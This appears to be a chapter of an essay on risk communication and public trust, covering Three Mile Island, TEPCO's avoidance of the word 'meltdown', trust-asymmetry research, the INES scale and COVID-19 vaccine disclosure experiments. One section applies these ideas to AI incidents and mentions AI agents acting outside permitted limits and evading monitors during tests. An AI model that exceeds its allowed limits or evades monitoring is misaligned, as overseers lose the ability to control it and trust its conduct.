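Before the accident, Met Ed reported difficulties at the reactor in weekly press releases, but the President's Commission found that local journalists did not pursue this information and often did not understand it. This fits O'Neill's argument that disclosure does little good unless someone competent can check it. The Commission also found that Met Ed lost its credibility with officials and the news media because of how it handled information over the first three days, including its slowness to confirm bad news. From the third day, a single NRC official, Harold Denton, made all statements from the site about the state of the plant, which reduced the confusion somewhat.

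The loss of credibility was warranted, because Met Ed had repeatedly made confident statements that turned out to be wrong. But its reassurance about health was close to the truth. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues judged in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) that the radioactivity released was unlikely to kill anyone. Someone who believed Met Ed that morning was nearly right about the danger, but their trust was still unwarranted, because the company did not understand the state of its own reactor.

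### The word "meltdown" at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) knew more than Met Ed had, but avoided the word "meltdown". A tsunami disabled its Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011. Three days later, TEPCO told the authorities that a computer simulation had estimated that 25 to 55 per cent of the fuel was damaged. TEPCO's manual classed anything above 5 per cent as a meltdown, according to *TEPCO head blamed for late mention of ‘meltdown’*, a press account of a later inquiry. But for two months TEPCO spoke publicly of "core damage". It first used "meltdown" in May, after another simulation showed that almost all the fuel in one reactor had melted.

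The manual's definition of "meltdown" became public only in February 2016, and TEPCO then asked three lawyers to investigate. They reported in June that Masataka Shimizu, the company's president in 2011, had told officials not to use the word. The Japan Times (2016) reported that the lawyers thought it highly likely that the government had pressured Shimizu. Someone in the government had been unhappy that TEPCO released a photograph of a wrecked reactor building without warning. But the lawyers found no proof of pressure, and former officials denied it.

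*DPJ leaders deny urging cover-up of Fukushima meltdown* reports that the lawyers also thought it difficult to call the delay a deliberate cover-up. Five days later, however, TEPCO's new president, Naomi Hirose, said, "I would say it was a coverup," according to CTV News. In its own statement, TEPCO apologised for the failings of its "previous leadership" and added that they did not represent "the TEPCO of today" (TEPCO, 2016).

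The phrase "core damage" was literally true, much as "there is no evidence" had been true of BSE. But residents could not have guessed from the phrase that the damage was at least five times the company's own threshold for a meltdown.

Japanese trust in nuclear safety and regulation fell significantly after the Fukushima accident, while British attitudes to nuclear power did not change significantly, according to a summary by UKERC, a British energy research centre. *Acceptance of nuclear power* (Siegrist and Visschers, 2013) surveyed 463 people in German-speaking Switzerland in autumn 2010, March 2011 and October 2011, and found that the accident reduced acceptance. These findings don't isolate the effect of TEPCO's wording. People had just watched reactor buildings explode, which was a good reason to think less of nuclear safety whatever the company called the accident. The British and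 Japanese surveys also ended in 2011, so they can't show whether the 2016 admission restored any trust in TEPCO's honesty or reduced it further.

### Dread, the unknown and accidents as signals

Three Mile Island probably killed nobody, yet it brought stricter regulation, greater public opposition and enormous costs to the industry. Counting deaths cannot explain this. In the technical sense, risk is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues found that lay people judge it differently. They asked people to rate dozens of hazards on characteristics such as how new and how controllable they were, and used factor analysis, a method for finding ratings that rise and fall together, to reduce the characteristics to two main dimensions:

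- **Dread risk** is high when people see a hazard as uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and capable of killing many at once.
- **Unknown risk** is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science or slow to show its effects.

Nuclear power scored high on both. In one of these studies, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed expected deaths, unlike the public's. Some of that gap is error, but some reflects a reasonable preference, since people may object more to a danger others impose on them than to an equally deadly one they choose.

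People also treat an accident as evidence about future accidents, which Slovic called its signal value. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of a train wreck, which may kill many people but cause little alarm beyond the victims' families and friends, because everyone understands roughly how trains crash. By contrast, a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory may cause great alarm if people conclude that nobody understands or controls the technology and that worse will follow.

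Official statements can be signals too. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of regulators who announce that a contaminant in the water supply poses a very low risk compared with other risks. Even if the comparison is accurate, the public may conclude that the regulators don't care about the people who will be harmed, and trust them less.

### The social amplification of risk

Social amplification of risk is the process by which media, institutions and groups make the response to an event larger or smaller than its direct harm. Kasperson and colleagues borrowed the idea from communications theory, in which each transmitter strengthens some signals and weakens others before passing them on. The process runs roughly as follows:

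1. An event occurs, and most people learn of it from others rather than at first hand.
2. Scientists, companies, agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends pass the information on. Each of them selects part of it, interprets that part and attaches values to it.
3. People compare their interpretation with those of their peers and decide whether to tolerate the risk or act against it.
4. Their actions have secondary effects, such as lost sales, lower property prices, new regulation or distrust of institutions.
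5. Other people notice these effects and respond in turn, so the consequences spread like ripples to other companies, industries and countries.

An accident can also harm firms that did nothing wrong. Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French producers celebrated at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers fell by more than a quarter.

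Four features of information strengthen the effect: its volume, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what it symbolises. At Three Mile Island, dramatic reports that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor within two days frightened people around the world, though the reactor held too little oxygen for an explosion. Biased coverage doesn't seem to explain the alarm, because the President's Commission found that the news media quoted more reassuring than alarming statements about the accident's status. Kasperson and colleagues doubt that reassurance can cancel out a frightening message, however balanced the coverage.

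Experiments support the part about disputes. In *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (1993), Sandman, Miller and colleagues gave people invented news stories about a public agency. In two of the experiments, readers perceived more risk when the story described a meeting full of distrust and controversy, even though the risk information was the same.

The same process can make people underestimate a risk. Kasperson and colleagues mention indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, which worried the public far less than the evidence justified. A company that hopes its incidents will attract little attention may therefore be hoping that people worry less than they should.

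Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk that society then distorts, because social responses partly determine the consequences. But the word "amplification" implies an original signal of some definite size. Their claim is partly right, since lost livelihoods and lost confidence are real harms that a count of deaths leaves out. To judge trust, however, we can still ask whether residents have an accurate idea of their radiation dose, or of how often the operator tells the truth. Kasperson and colleagues also present their work as a framework, not a finished theory, and leave open whether it could ever predict responses to a particular risk. A later assessment for Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE (2001), found the framework useful for raising questions but not a full explanation, and found that the public actively interprets risk information.

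### Does bad news count for more than good?

*Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) is the main source of the trust asymmetry claim, that bad news lowers trust more than equally important good news raises it. Participants read 45 news items about a fictitious nuclear plant. They treated each item as if it were the only one and said whether it would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management, and by how much.

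Slovic originally reported only how many people chose the most extreme answers. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) describes a re-analysis of all the answers, on a scale from −7 to +7, in which the asymmetry remained. The average good item raised trust by 3.07 points, while the average bad item lowered it by 4.73.

Among the individual items, a local board with the authority to close the plant raised participants' trust the most. Such a board is a check on the managers rather than just a promise from them. Notifying neighbours of problems also raised trust. A serious accident that the plant brought under control lowered trust less than a cover-up or falsified records did.

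Nothing in the design ensured that the good and bad items were equally important, and often they can't be. Suppose a well-run plant falsifies its records in 1 year out of 100 and a badly run plant does so in 20 out of 100. A resident thinks it equally likely that the local plant is of either kind. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is well run after a year in which falsification comes to light is

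0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20) ≈ 0.05,

and after a year with no falsification it is

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.80) ≈ 0.55.

The bad year lowers the resident's confidence by about 45 percentage points, and the good year raises it by about 5. After one falsification, the resident would need about 14 clean years to get back to 50 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show that a perfectly rational person can lose trust quickly and regain it slowly. The asymmetry therefore doesn't prove that the public overreacts. That depends on how much more often the bad event happens in badly run organisations than in well-run ones.

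### Limits of the asymmetry

Another possible cause of the asymmetry is that people find bad news more believable. *Better Negative than Positive?* (Siegrist and Cvetkovich, 2001) found in three studies that people had more confidence in research indicating a health danger than in research indicating little risk. In the first study, this held regardless of how credible the source was.

Later experiments showed that whether bad news has the larger effect depends on what people already think. Eiser and White report that when White, Pahl and colleagues repeated the test with food colourings, bad news had the larger effect only among participants who already disliked them. With vitamins, which people generally like, good news tended to have the larger effect. Earlier researchers had asked about things that most participants already disliked, which partly explains why they found that bad news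 generally had the larger effect.

Prior trust matters in the same way. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) found that people who distrusted the nuclear industry rated both good and bad news about it less positively than people who trusted it, and found the bad news more informative. Eiser and two colleagues found a similar pattern after a real accident. Shortly before the Chernobyl accident, they had surveyed people living about 16 kilometres from a nuclear plant, and they questioned the same people again afterwards. Opposition rose only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still strongly predicted their later ones.

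Disclosing a failure may not calibrate trust well, because the people who most need to hear about it are those who trust the company too much, and they are the most likely to dismiss it as an exception.

White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, tested whether the kind of news mattered. They sorted Slovic's items into single events, such as an accident, and policies, such as careful selection and training of staff. They then ran a new experiment with items written for it. The table gives the average size of the change in trust, with a maximum of 7 for Slovic's data and 3 for the new experiment.

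| | Good news | Bad news | Bad divided by good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovic's data, events | 2.50 | 5.10 | 2.0 |
| Slovic's data, policies | 3.64 | 4.35 | 1.2 |
| New experiment, events | 0.83 | 1.55 | 1.9 |
| New experiment, policies | 1.69 | 1.68 | 1.0 |

A bad event changed trust about twice as much as a good one, but good and bad policies had nearly equal effects. This makes sense because a policy covers many occasions, while one good event is weak evidence. When White and Eiser attributed the same news to pharmaceutical companies, which participants viewed more favourably than nuclear ones, good policies changed trust more than bad ones.

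### Admitted and concealed mistakes

Eiser and White also describe an experiment in which participants read about managers of a nuclear plant who either recognised a danger, missed one, raised a false alarm or correctly judged that there was no danger. In half the cases, the managers were open about what had happened. On a scale from −3 to +3, trust rose by an average of 0.22 points when managers were open and fell by 0.80 when they were not.

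Hazard managers who openly admitted a false alarm gained even more trust than those who correctly spotted a real danger. Missing a danger lowered trust heavily only when the managers concealed it. Trust fell much less when they publicly admitted having ignored corrosion that led to a toxic release. *The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers* (White and Johnson, 2010) combined seven studies and confirmed that accuracy, caution and openness all affect trust.

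On this evidence TEPCO chose badly, since it missed a danger and then hid how serious the result was. But participants in these experiments always learned about the concealment. A real company weighs the harm from admitting a failure against the harm from being caught hiding it and the chance of being caught. When that chance is small, secrecy may protect its reputation better. The experiments also asked people to predict their reactions to a single invented event, so they can't show how people would respond to a fifth honest false alarm. Eiser and White themselves cite the story of the boy who cried wolf.

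Mistakes also affected trust in people who had not made them. After reading about a doctor who wrongly judged a situation safe, participants trusted doctors in general less, though their trust in that doctor fell more. A careful company may therefore be harmed by a careless rival's failure, as the French cheesemakers were by the Swiss failure.

### A severity scale for the public

In 1990 the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), so that authorities could tell the public promptly and consistently how serious an event was. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Three Mile Island is rated level 5, while Chernobyl and Fukushima are rated level 7.

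Assessors consider harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers that contain radioactive material, and the loss of "defence in depth", the layers of protection meant to stop one fault from becoming an accident. An event can therefore rate highly without hurting anyone. A 1989 fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain released no radioactivity, but it rates 3 because it disabled so many safety systems. Because ratings reflect lost protection as well as harm, the scale in effect includes an official estimate of signal value.

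Fukushima exposed two weaknesses in the international scale for rating nuclear accidents. The Japanese authorities first gave a provisional rating of 4, raised it to 5 within a week, and raised it to 7 a month after the tsunami. Someone following the ratings could have thought the accident was still getting much worse, when much of the change came from better estimates of what had already happened. The scale also has no level above 7, so the final rating put Fukushima level with Chernobyl, although the Japanese regulator estimated at the time that Fukushima had released about a tenth as much radioactivity.

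There is little direct evidence on whether INES helps people judge events. A good experiment would give comparable groups the same reports of minor and serious events, with and without the ratings, and measure whether the ratings brought the gap between people's judgements of the two kinds closer to the actual difference in severity. Showing that ratings calm people would not be enough, since ratings that calmed people about a level 5 accident would have failed.

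The two accidents show how people can weaken a fixed scale. Met Ed's emergency plan defined a general emergency, but the company's spokesman dismissed the term as red tape. TEPCO's president told staff not to use the word "meltdown", although the company's manual defined it. A definition published in advance would at least have let outsiders notice that the companies' statements didn't match it.

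### Which AI incidents will cause alarm, and when they should

Some AI incidents have most of the features that make people react strongly. When an AI agent acts outside its permitted limits, as in some of the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026, the failure is unfamiliar. The public can't observe what went wrong inside the model, experts disagree about what it implies, and some think a similar failure in a more capable system could be catastrophic. Decades of films about rogue machines have also given such failures a symbolic meaning. Slovic's dimensions and the theory of social amplification both suggest that such an incident could cause great alarm without harming anyone.

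Kasperson and colleagues note that direct experience of a risky activity, such as driving, can instead reassure people. People who use a chatbot every day may treat its invented facts as routine, like minor car accidents, even if those errors do more total harm than rarer and stranger failures. So the public may be too afraid of the rare failures and complacent about the common ones.

A large reaction to a harmless incident is justified when the incident shows that a more serious one is more likely than people had reason to think. This depends on whether the cause is still present, whether it exists elsewhere, and whether a planned safeguard or luck prevented the harm. By this standard, much of the reaction to Three Mile Island was reasonable. The containment building held most of the radioactivity, as its designers intended. But the operators' training had helped turn a minor fault into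 a severe accident, and the operators dismissed the sound of a hydrogen explosion as a slamming ventilation damper. The fault that probably started the accident had occurred at least twice before, and Met Ed had not corrected it. An observer who learned these things had good reason to ask whether other plants trained their operators any better.

An AI incident can be stronger evidence of a wider weakness than a fault at one reactor, because a developer may run many copies of the same model. If an agent evades its monitors during a test and does no damage, every copy that customers are using may have the same tendency. But if the monitors caught the agent immediately and the developer had already published how often such attempts occur, the incident adds little new evidence and should change few minds. The public can't distinguish these cases if it is told only that nobody was harmed.

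Even a justified reaction can lead to the wrong remedy. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks. Kasperson and colleagues point out that shutting down and restarting are by far the riskiest stages of running a reactor, much as take-off and landing are for an aircraft.

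## Telling people about vaccine side effects

The effects of what officials say are easier to study with vaccines than after a nuclear accident, when they are hard to separate from the effects of the accident itself. In early 2021, millions of adults were deciding whether to take a new COVID-19 vaccine, and researchers could randomly give them different messages about it.

The vaccines prevented serious illness and seldom did serious harm, but people who heard about the harm might refuse them, and some of those who refused would die. A health authority that kept quiet about the harm might persuade more people to get vaccinated but later lose their trust. To test this, researchers had to measure willingness to take the vaccine separately from trust in the authorities.

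### Experiments in Denmark and the United States

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on representative samples of more than 13,000 people, about half Danes and half Americans. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data so that they couldn't choose a more flattering analysis afterwards. Some participants read a vague, reassuring message about a vaccine, while others read a transparent message describing either favourable or unfavourable features. In a first version of the work, from 2020, the favourable message described a fictional vaccine that was 70 per cent effective and had serious side effects in 1 person in 10,000.

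People who read a plain description of a vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to take it, but they trusted the health authorities more. A vague message didn't make people more willing to take the vaccine, and it lowered their trust in the authorities and made them more inclined to believe conspiracy theories.

A press account, Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, goes further and says that vague messages lowered acceptance. Both statements can be true if they use different comparisons. Acceptance was lower after vague messages than after open messages about a good vaccine, and no higher than after open messages about a flawed one. The 2020 version had no group that read nothing, so it could rank the messages but couldn't show which ones had raised or lowered acceptance from its starting level.

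It was reasonable for acceptance to fall, because people should be less willing to take a vaccine with worse side effects. Whether they became too reluctant depends on whether those who refused would have been better off taking it. Petersen calls their hesitancy "reason-based" because they are reacting to a fact, and a doctor can explain why the vaccine may still be worth taking. Trusting the open authority more was also reasonable as a judgement of its honesty, because it had told readers something it could have left out.

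### Why vague reassurance gained nothing

Petersen's explanation is that people notice when officials avoid specifics, become uncertain, and suspect that someone is misleading them. This suspicion can be rational. Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a new vaccine has good safety figures. She expects officials to be vague 10 per cent of the time when the figures are good and 80 per cent of the time when they are bad. After she hears a vague statement, the probability that the figures are good is

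(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.33.

Nobody has told her anything bad about the vaccine, but her confidence has fallen from 80 to 33 per cent. The numbers are invented, and Petersen and colleagues did not test whether participants reasoned this way. But the example suggests that vagueness is harmless when people expect officials to be equally vague whatever the figures are. In that case she would learn nothing from their vagueness and would stay at 80 per cent. This may partly explain why "It is safe to eat beef" lasted as long as it did, since few people in 1990 expected a minister to quote probabilities.

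Officials can also give a precise number that they have adjusted for its effect on the public. Wegwarth, Hertwig and colleagues (2024) recall in *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* that Anthony Fauci, the chief medical adviser to the US president, first said that the country would reach herd immunity when 60 to 70 per cent of people were vaccinated. He raised the figure in steps to 85 per cent, then explained that his earlier statements had partly reflected what he thought the public would accept. This resembles the well-leading that John defends and Moore criticises. Anyone who heard the explanation had good reason to wonder which of his other numbers Fauci had chosen for their effect.

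### Real trial results changed little

Researchers can make a fictional vaccine as bad as they like, but two experiments at Cambridge used real information and found that it made almost no difference. In January 2021, for *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects*, researchers randomly assigned 2,097 British adults to read one of four texts about the new vaccines or nothing. The most detailed text was a table of results from a trial of the Moderna vaccine, without the brand name. It gave the vaccine's efficacy as 95.5 per cent for younger adults and 86.2 per cent for people over 65. It also showed that about 90 per cent of younger adults who got the vaccine had pain at the injection site, compared with 19 per cent of those who got a placebo.

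None of this significantly changed people's intentions, their belief that the vaccines worked, or their worry about side effects. The sample had a 95 per cent chance of detecting what statisticians conventionally call a small effect, so a large effect is unlikely. A second experiment, with 2,217 people, added warnings that vaccination gives incomplete protection and that people should keep taking precautions. The warnings did not make people more likely to take precautions. Nor did they make the vaccines seem less effective, and some versions made the vaccines seem more effective.

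These findings don't conflict with the Danish and American ones. A disclosure lowers acceptance when it is worse than people expected, but the trial results in the table were mostly good news, and a sore arm is a minor harm that many people expect. So the Cambridge results don't show that disclosing a rare fatal side effect would have left acceptance unchanged.

Openness didn't make the messages less credible either. Kerr and colleagues (2022) compared a message from the National Health Service website that encouraged vaccination with messages written to inform. The informative messages gave risks and benefits, stated the uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and corrected likely misunderstandings. According to a summary by The Communication Initiative, 2,928 British adults each read one message. The Harvard Chan School reports that readers found the balanced approach no less trustworthy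 than the persuasive one. People who were initially neutral or negative about the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy. A second experiment, on messages about nuclear power, gave similar results.

The people most likely to suspect a sales pitch responded best to a message without one, though the effect was small and may not extend to people who are firmly hesitant. Between December 2022 and February 2023, Wegwarth and colleagues showed 763 vaccine-hesitant Germans four messages about a vaccine and asked which was most trustworthy. The messages differed in whether they used absolute or relative risk. If 10 in 1,000 unvaccinated people fall ill and 1 in 1,000 vaccinated people do, the vaccine cuts the risk by 90 per cent in relative terms and by 9 in 1,000 in absolute terms. A leaflet can mislead by giving the benefit as "90 per cent" and a harm of the same size as "9 in 1,000".

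| Message | Benefit given as | Harm given as | Ranked most trustworthy by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully transparent | Absolute risk | Absolute risk | 28.3% |
| Partially transparent | Absolute risk | Left out | 23.6% |
| Nontransparent | Relative risk | Left out | 29.0% |
| Deceptive | Relative risk | Absolute risk | 19.1% |

If participants had chosen at random, each message would have got 25 per cent. They were somewhat wary of the deceptive message, but they trusted the message that left out all harms as much as the one that disclosed them. This is a bad result for warranted trust, because participants' trust depended only weakly on how honest the message was, and an organisation could hide the harms without losing any of that trust.

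Yet many of the same people said they wanted the missing facts. Of the 340 who thought officials had left something out during the pandemic, 42 per cent ranked detailed figures on side effects as the most important omission. About a third of all participants said that official communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and nine in ten of these called the communication incomprehensible. These are people's own explanations, given two years later, and someone who already disliked vaccines might well blame official communication for it. But if the explanations are even partly right, people can fail to notice that a message is incomplete and still object to it once events contradict it.

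### Uncertainty, honest and exaggerated

Wynne's interviews did not show whether a more modest forecast would have protected the Cumbrian farmers' trust. Stedtnitz and colleagues came close to testing this in a December 2020 experiment on 2,165 people. They told participants how safe and effective a hypothetical vaccine was, with or without a confidence interval, the range within which the true figure probably lay. Admitting the uncertainty did not reduce belief in the figures or willingness to take the vaccine. Participants then learned that the results were worse than expected but still within the range. Those who had seen the range lost less confidence in the vaccine.

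Warning people about the uncertainty did no harm at first and helped later. The protection was only partial, as it should be, because people who learn that a vaccine works less well than the best estimate have learned something bad about it, even if someone warned them. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect on trust also depends on whether the evidence agrees with people's existing beliefs.

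An authority can also admit to uncertainty that does not exist. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped telling the public that there was no link between vaccines and autism, which is what the research shows, and began saying that a link could not be ruled out. For *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), Robert Böhm and colleagues showed nearly 3,000 Americans the old text, the new text, or neither. People who read the new text thought vaccines were riskier and were less willing to take them. They also trusted the health authority less and were more open to conspiracy theories. According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, the effect was similar whatever people's politics.

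The new text admitted more doubt than the old one and would seem more open by that measure, but it made people's beliefs about vaccines less accurate. Readers also trusted the CDC less, which was a change in the right direction, whatever their reasons, because an agency that overstates doubt about a well-studied question deserves less trust.

Bad news about a vaccine raised trust in the authorities in Petersen's experiments but lowered it here. This may be because Petersen's participants read definite facts, while the CDC's new text contained only a suspicion that contradicted what the agency had said for years. No experiment has directly compared the two kinds of message. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) says the researchers don't oppose openness about scientific uncertainty, but want authorities to state it in proportion to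 the whole body of evidence.

### Raw reports of harm

The United States also publishes raw reports of possible side effects. Anyone can submit a report to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) when someone falls ill or dies after a vaccination, whatever the cause. Researchers search the reports for patterns that might reveal a real danger, and campaigners can search them too because the database is public.

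TribLive describes how Children's Health Defense, a group that opposes vaccination, used VAERS reports in a newsletter headlined "VAERS Reports of Deaths After Covid Near 16,000". The group typically quotes the numbers correctly but leaves out that the vaccine did not necessarily cause a death that followed it. Some people also suspect that activists have inflated the totals by submitting reports themselves.

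A simple calculation shows how little such a total means by itself. Suppose 100 million people get a completely harmless injection, and 1 in 100 of them would die in any given year anyway. Then

100,000,000 × 0.01 / 52 ≈ 19,000

of them will die within a week of the injection by coincidence. A count of 16,000 deaths is therefore compatible with a harmless vaccine. It is also compatible with a dangerous one, since many deaths go unreported. To tell the difference, researchers need to know how many deaths to expect among similar people who did not have the injection, or they need to find an illness so unusual that even a few cases stand out. The AstraZeneca vaccine caused an illness of that kind, in which blood clots appear together with a low count of platelets, the cells that make blood clot.

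A reader who sees only the total number of reports may become too afraid, even without believing anything false about the database. Closing the database would be a poor remedy because outsiders would lose a way to check the authorities, and Petersen's results suggest people would suspect the worst. A better remedy would be to print the expected number beside every count, and to have competent people investigate the serious reports and publish what they find. AI incident databases need this too, since their totals can rise just because more people use AI or report its failures.

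### The AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson pauses

In March 2021 European regulators disclosed a possible side effect of the AstraZeneca vaccine and acted on it at the same time. Austria suspended one batch on 7 March, after reports of blood clots, and Denmark, Norway and Iceland suspended the vaccine on 11 March. By 16 March, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*, 17 EU countries had suspended its use. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, investigated 37 cases of clots, and on 18 March it declared the vaccine safe and said its benefits outweighed its risks. Most countries then resumed using it. Commentators had criticised the pauses, one calling them "A magnificent example of European failure", and predicted that they would wreck public confidence.

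*Did the European suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine decrease vaccine acceptance* (Petersen, Jørgensen and Lindholt, 2021) used an ongoing survey of about 500 people a month in each of eight Western countries. The March survey began on 10 March, the day before the Nordic suspensions of the AstraZeneca vaccine. From 11 March, the share of people who said they would follow official advice to take an approved vaccine fell by an average of 8 percentage points. It fell by 11 points in the five countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine that week, and did not change significantly in Hungary, Britain and the United States, which never suspended it. Acceptance partly recovered in April.

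People in Britain could read about the clots as easily as people in Italy, so this pattern suggests that the reactions of their own or neighbouring authorities made the difference. But there are other explanations. The United States wasn't using the AstraZeneca vaccine, for instance, and British readers may have felt some loyalty to a vaccine from Oxford. The "before" measurement also comes from a single day, with only about 70 respondents in each country.

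Larger surveys found a smaller effect. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker, 2023) used weekly data on more than 35,000 people in the EU. The share who said they were unlikely to get vaccinated rose by 4 percentage points in the week after the suspensions, and the effect mostly disappeared after that. Nearly all of the increase came from people with low trust in science, while those with high trust were as willing as before.

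Two surveys found no change in general willingness. *Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness after safety concerns over Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine* reports a Danish survey in which the same 1,500 or so people gave almost the same answers in February and late March. Petersen, Jørgensen and Lindholt object that acceptance had been rising until 10 March, so a comparison with February would hide a fall. This is a fair point, but they acknowledge that another Danish survey, with daily data and a plain yes-or-no question, found no drop. Their own measure counted "neither agree nor disagree" as a refusal, so many of the people behind the 8-point fall may have become unsure without deciding against vaccination.

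The number of people who got vaccinated is better evidence than what people told pollsters, and it hardly changed. Vageesh Jain and Paula Lorgelly compared vaccination in 9 European countries that paused the vaccine with 19 that did not. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the countries that carried on from the change in those that paused, to cancel out whatever affected all of them equally. They found a decrease of less than 1 per cent, which was not statistically significant, according to PLOS Blogs' *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?*, a review of 12 studies. Shortages may have hidden a larger effect, since the data didn't show when expected deliveries failed to arrive.

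The AstraZeneca vaccine itself lost favour. Aarhus University reports that after the pause, Danes rated its safety at just over 5 out of 10 on average, compared with more than 8 for the Pfizer vaccine. In *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public’s vaccination intentions*, De Vries, Claassen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 2,628 Dutch people shortly before and after the Dutch suspension. Willingness to take COVID-19 vaccines in general didn't change significantly, but people were much less willing to take AstraZeneca's. Trust in the government's vaccination campaign fell by 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

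American regulators paused the single-dose Johnson & Johnson vaccine in April 2021 because of similar clots. In the surveys PLOS Blogs reviewed, people again thought less of the paused vaccine but did not become more worried about the others. It is harder to tell whether the pause slowed vaccination, because the rate was already falling, with more than half of American adults vaccinated, and a Baltimore factory that made the vaccine was having separate safety problems. South Africa followed with its own pause, though it had no other vaccine to offer its health workers, who waited two weeks as a large wave of infections was beginning.

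### Which falls in acceptance were warranted?

For many people it was reasonable to prefer another vaccine to AstraZeneca's. The International Vaccine Institute's *What does Denmark’s permanent suspension of both the AstraZeneca and Janssen* puts the risk of the clotting disorder at between four and ten cases per million. Whether that is worth avoiding depends on the cost of waiting for something else. Suppose someone who waits a month has a 1 in 100 chance of catching COVID-19 in that time. If the disease kills 1 in 1,000 people of their age, waiting carries a risk of death of

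0.01 × 0.001 = 10 per million,

which is about the same as the risk of a clot. If it kills 1 in 50 people of their age, the risk of waiting is 200 per million, and they should take the vaccine today. The infection figures are invented, but they show why a young Dane with a Pfizer appointment next month could sensibly refuse a vaccine that a 75-year-old in a bad outbreak should accept.

The Danish authorities reasoned in much the same way when they dropped the AstraZeneca vaccine from their programme in April, and later Johnson & Johnson's. In *Denmark continues its vaccine rollout without the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca*, the Danish Health Authority said it was "basically in agreement with EMA's assessment" and could understand why countries in a different situation would keep using the vaccine. Two regulators can read the same evidence and act differently without either being wrong,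 but people who see only the decisions may think one must be.

The brief rise in hesitancy about all COVID-19 vaccines is harder to defend, because the Pfizer vaccine works differently and nobody had linked it to these clots. But regulators were still investigating in the week before 18 March, so people who put off a decision for a few days were doing the same as the regulators. Hesitancy that lasted beyond the EMA's conclusion was less justified, and Carrieri and colleagues report little of it.

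The small fall in Dutch trust could be seen as warranted or unwarranted. A monitoring system that detects a few dozen cases among millions of vaccinations and triggers a response within days is working well, which should if anything raise trust. But de Vries and colleagues conclude that governments should tell people before introducing a vaccine that very rare side effects may appear. People who had not been warned had some reason to feel that the campaign had promised too much.

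A much clearer overreaction came after Australia suspended flu vaccination for under-fives in 2010 because young children were having convulsions with fever after the vaccine. Investigators traced the problem to one brand, and the programme resumed with brands that did not carry the extra risk. According to The BMJ's *Restoring confidence after the covid-19 Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine pause* (2021), the share of children vaccinated in Western Australia fell from 45.5 per cent in 2009 to 7.9 per cent in 2010, and was still only 17.3 per cent in 2011. The suspension explains much of the first fall. In 2011, however, parents were avoiding vaccines that were no more dangerous than those of 2009. They may have had reason to doubt the officials who had missed the problem, but many children went without protection as a result.

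People's circumstances probably explain more of the contrast than how each government worded its announcement. Europeans in 2021 were in the middle of a deadly epidemic and could switch to another brand. Parents in Western Australia could simply skip a flu vaccination, and had to take the officials' word that the remaining brands were safe.

### How far the experiments reach

*Lessons from COVID-19 for behavioural and communication interventions to enhance vaccine uptake* (Lewandowsky, Schmid and colleagues, 2023) draws on the pandemic research and advises health authorities to acknowledge uncertainty and not to over-reassure people or hide bad news. This is good advice, but nobody has measured whether openness now preserves trust for the next crisis, which is the usual argument for it. Petersen's participants read a message and then answered questions about trust. Nobody followed up a year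 later to see whether those who had read the open message trusted the authorities more or had taken the vaccine. Stedtnitz and colleagues added a later disappointment to their online survey, but a survey can't reproduce months of news, arguments with relatives and rival messages from campaigners.

The experiments also test a single message from a single source. In Carrieri's data, each additional point of trust in science on a ten-point scale was associated with about 3 points less hesitancy. This correlation can't show that an authority that gains a little trust by being open will gain a proportional amount of acceptance, because people who trust science also differ in many other ways from people who don't.

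The CDC's record since 2025 is the closest thing to a long-run test, because the agency's statements became less accurate while polls were tracking trust in it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported on surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, whose director, Kathleen Hall Jamieson, said that people shifted their trust to other organisations on important issues as the CDC changed its statements. Jamieson took this as a sign that the public was paying attention. The shift is also what warranted trust requires, since trust fell as the agency became less trustworthy.

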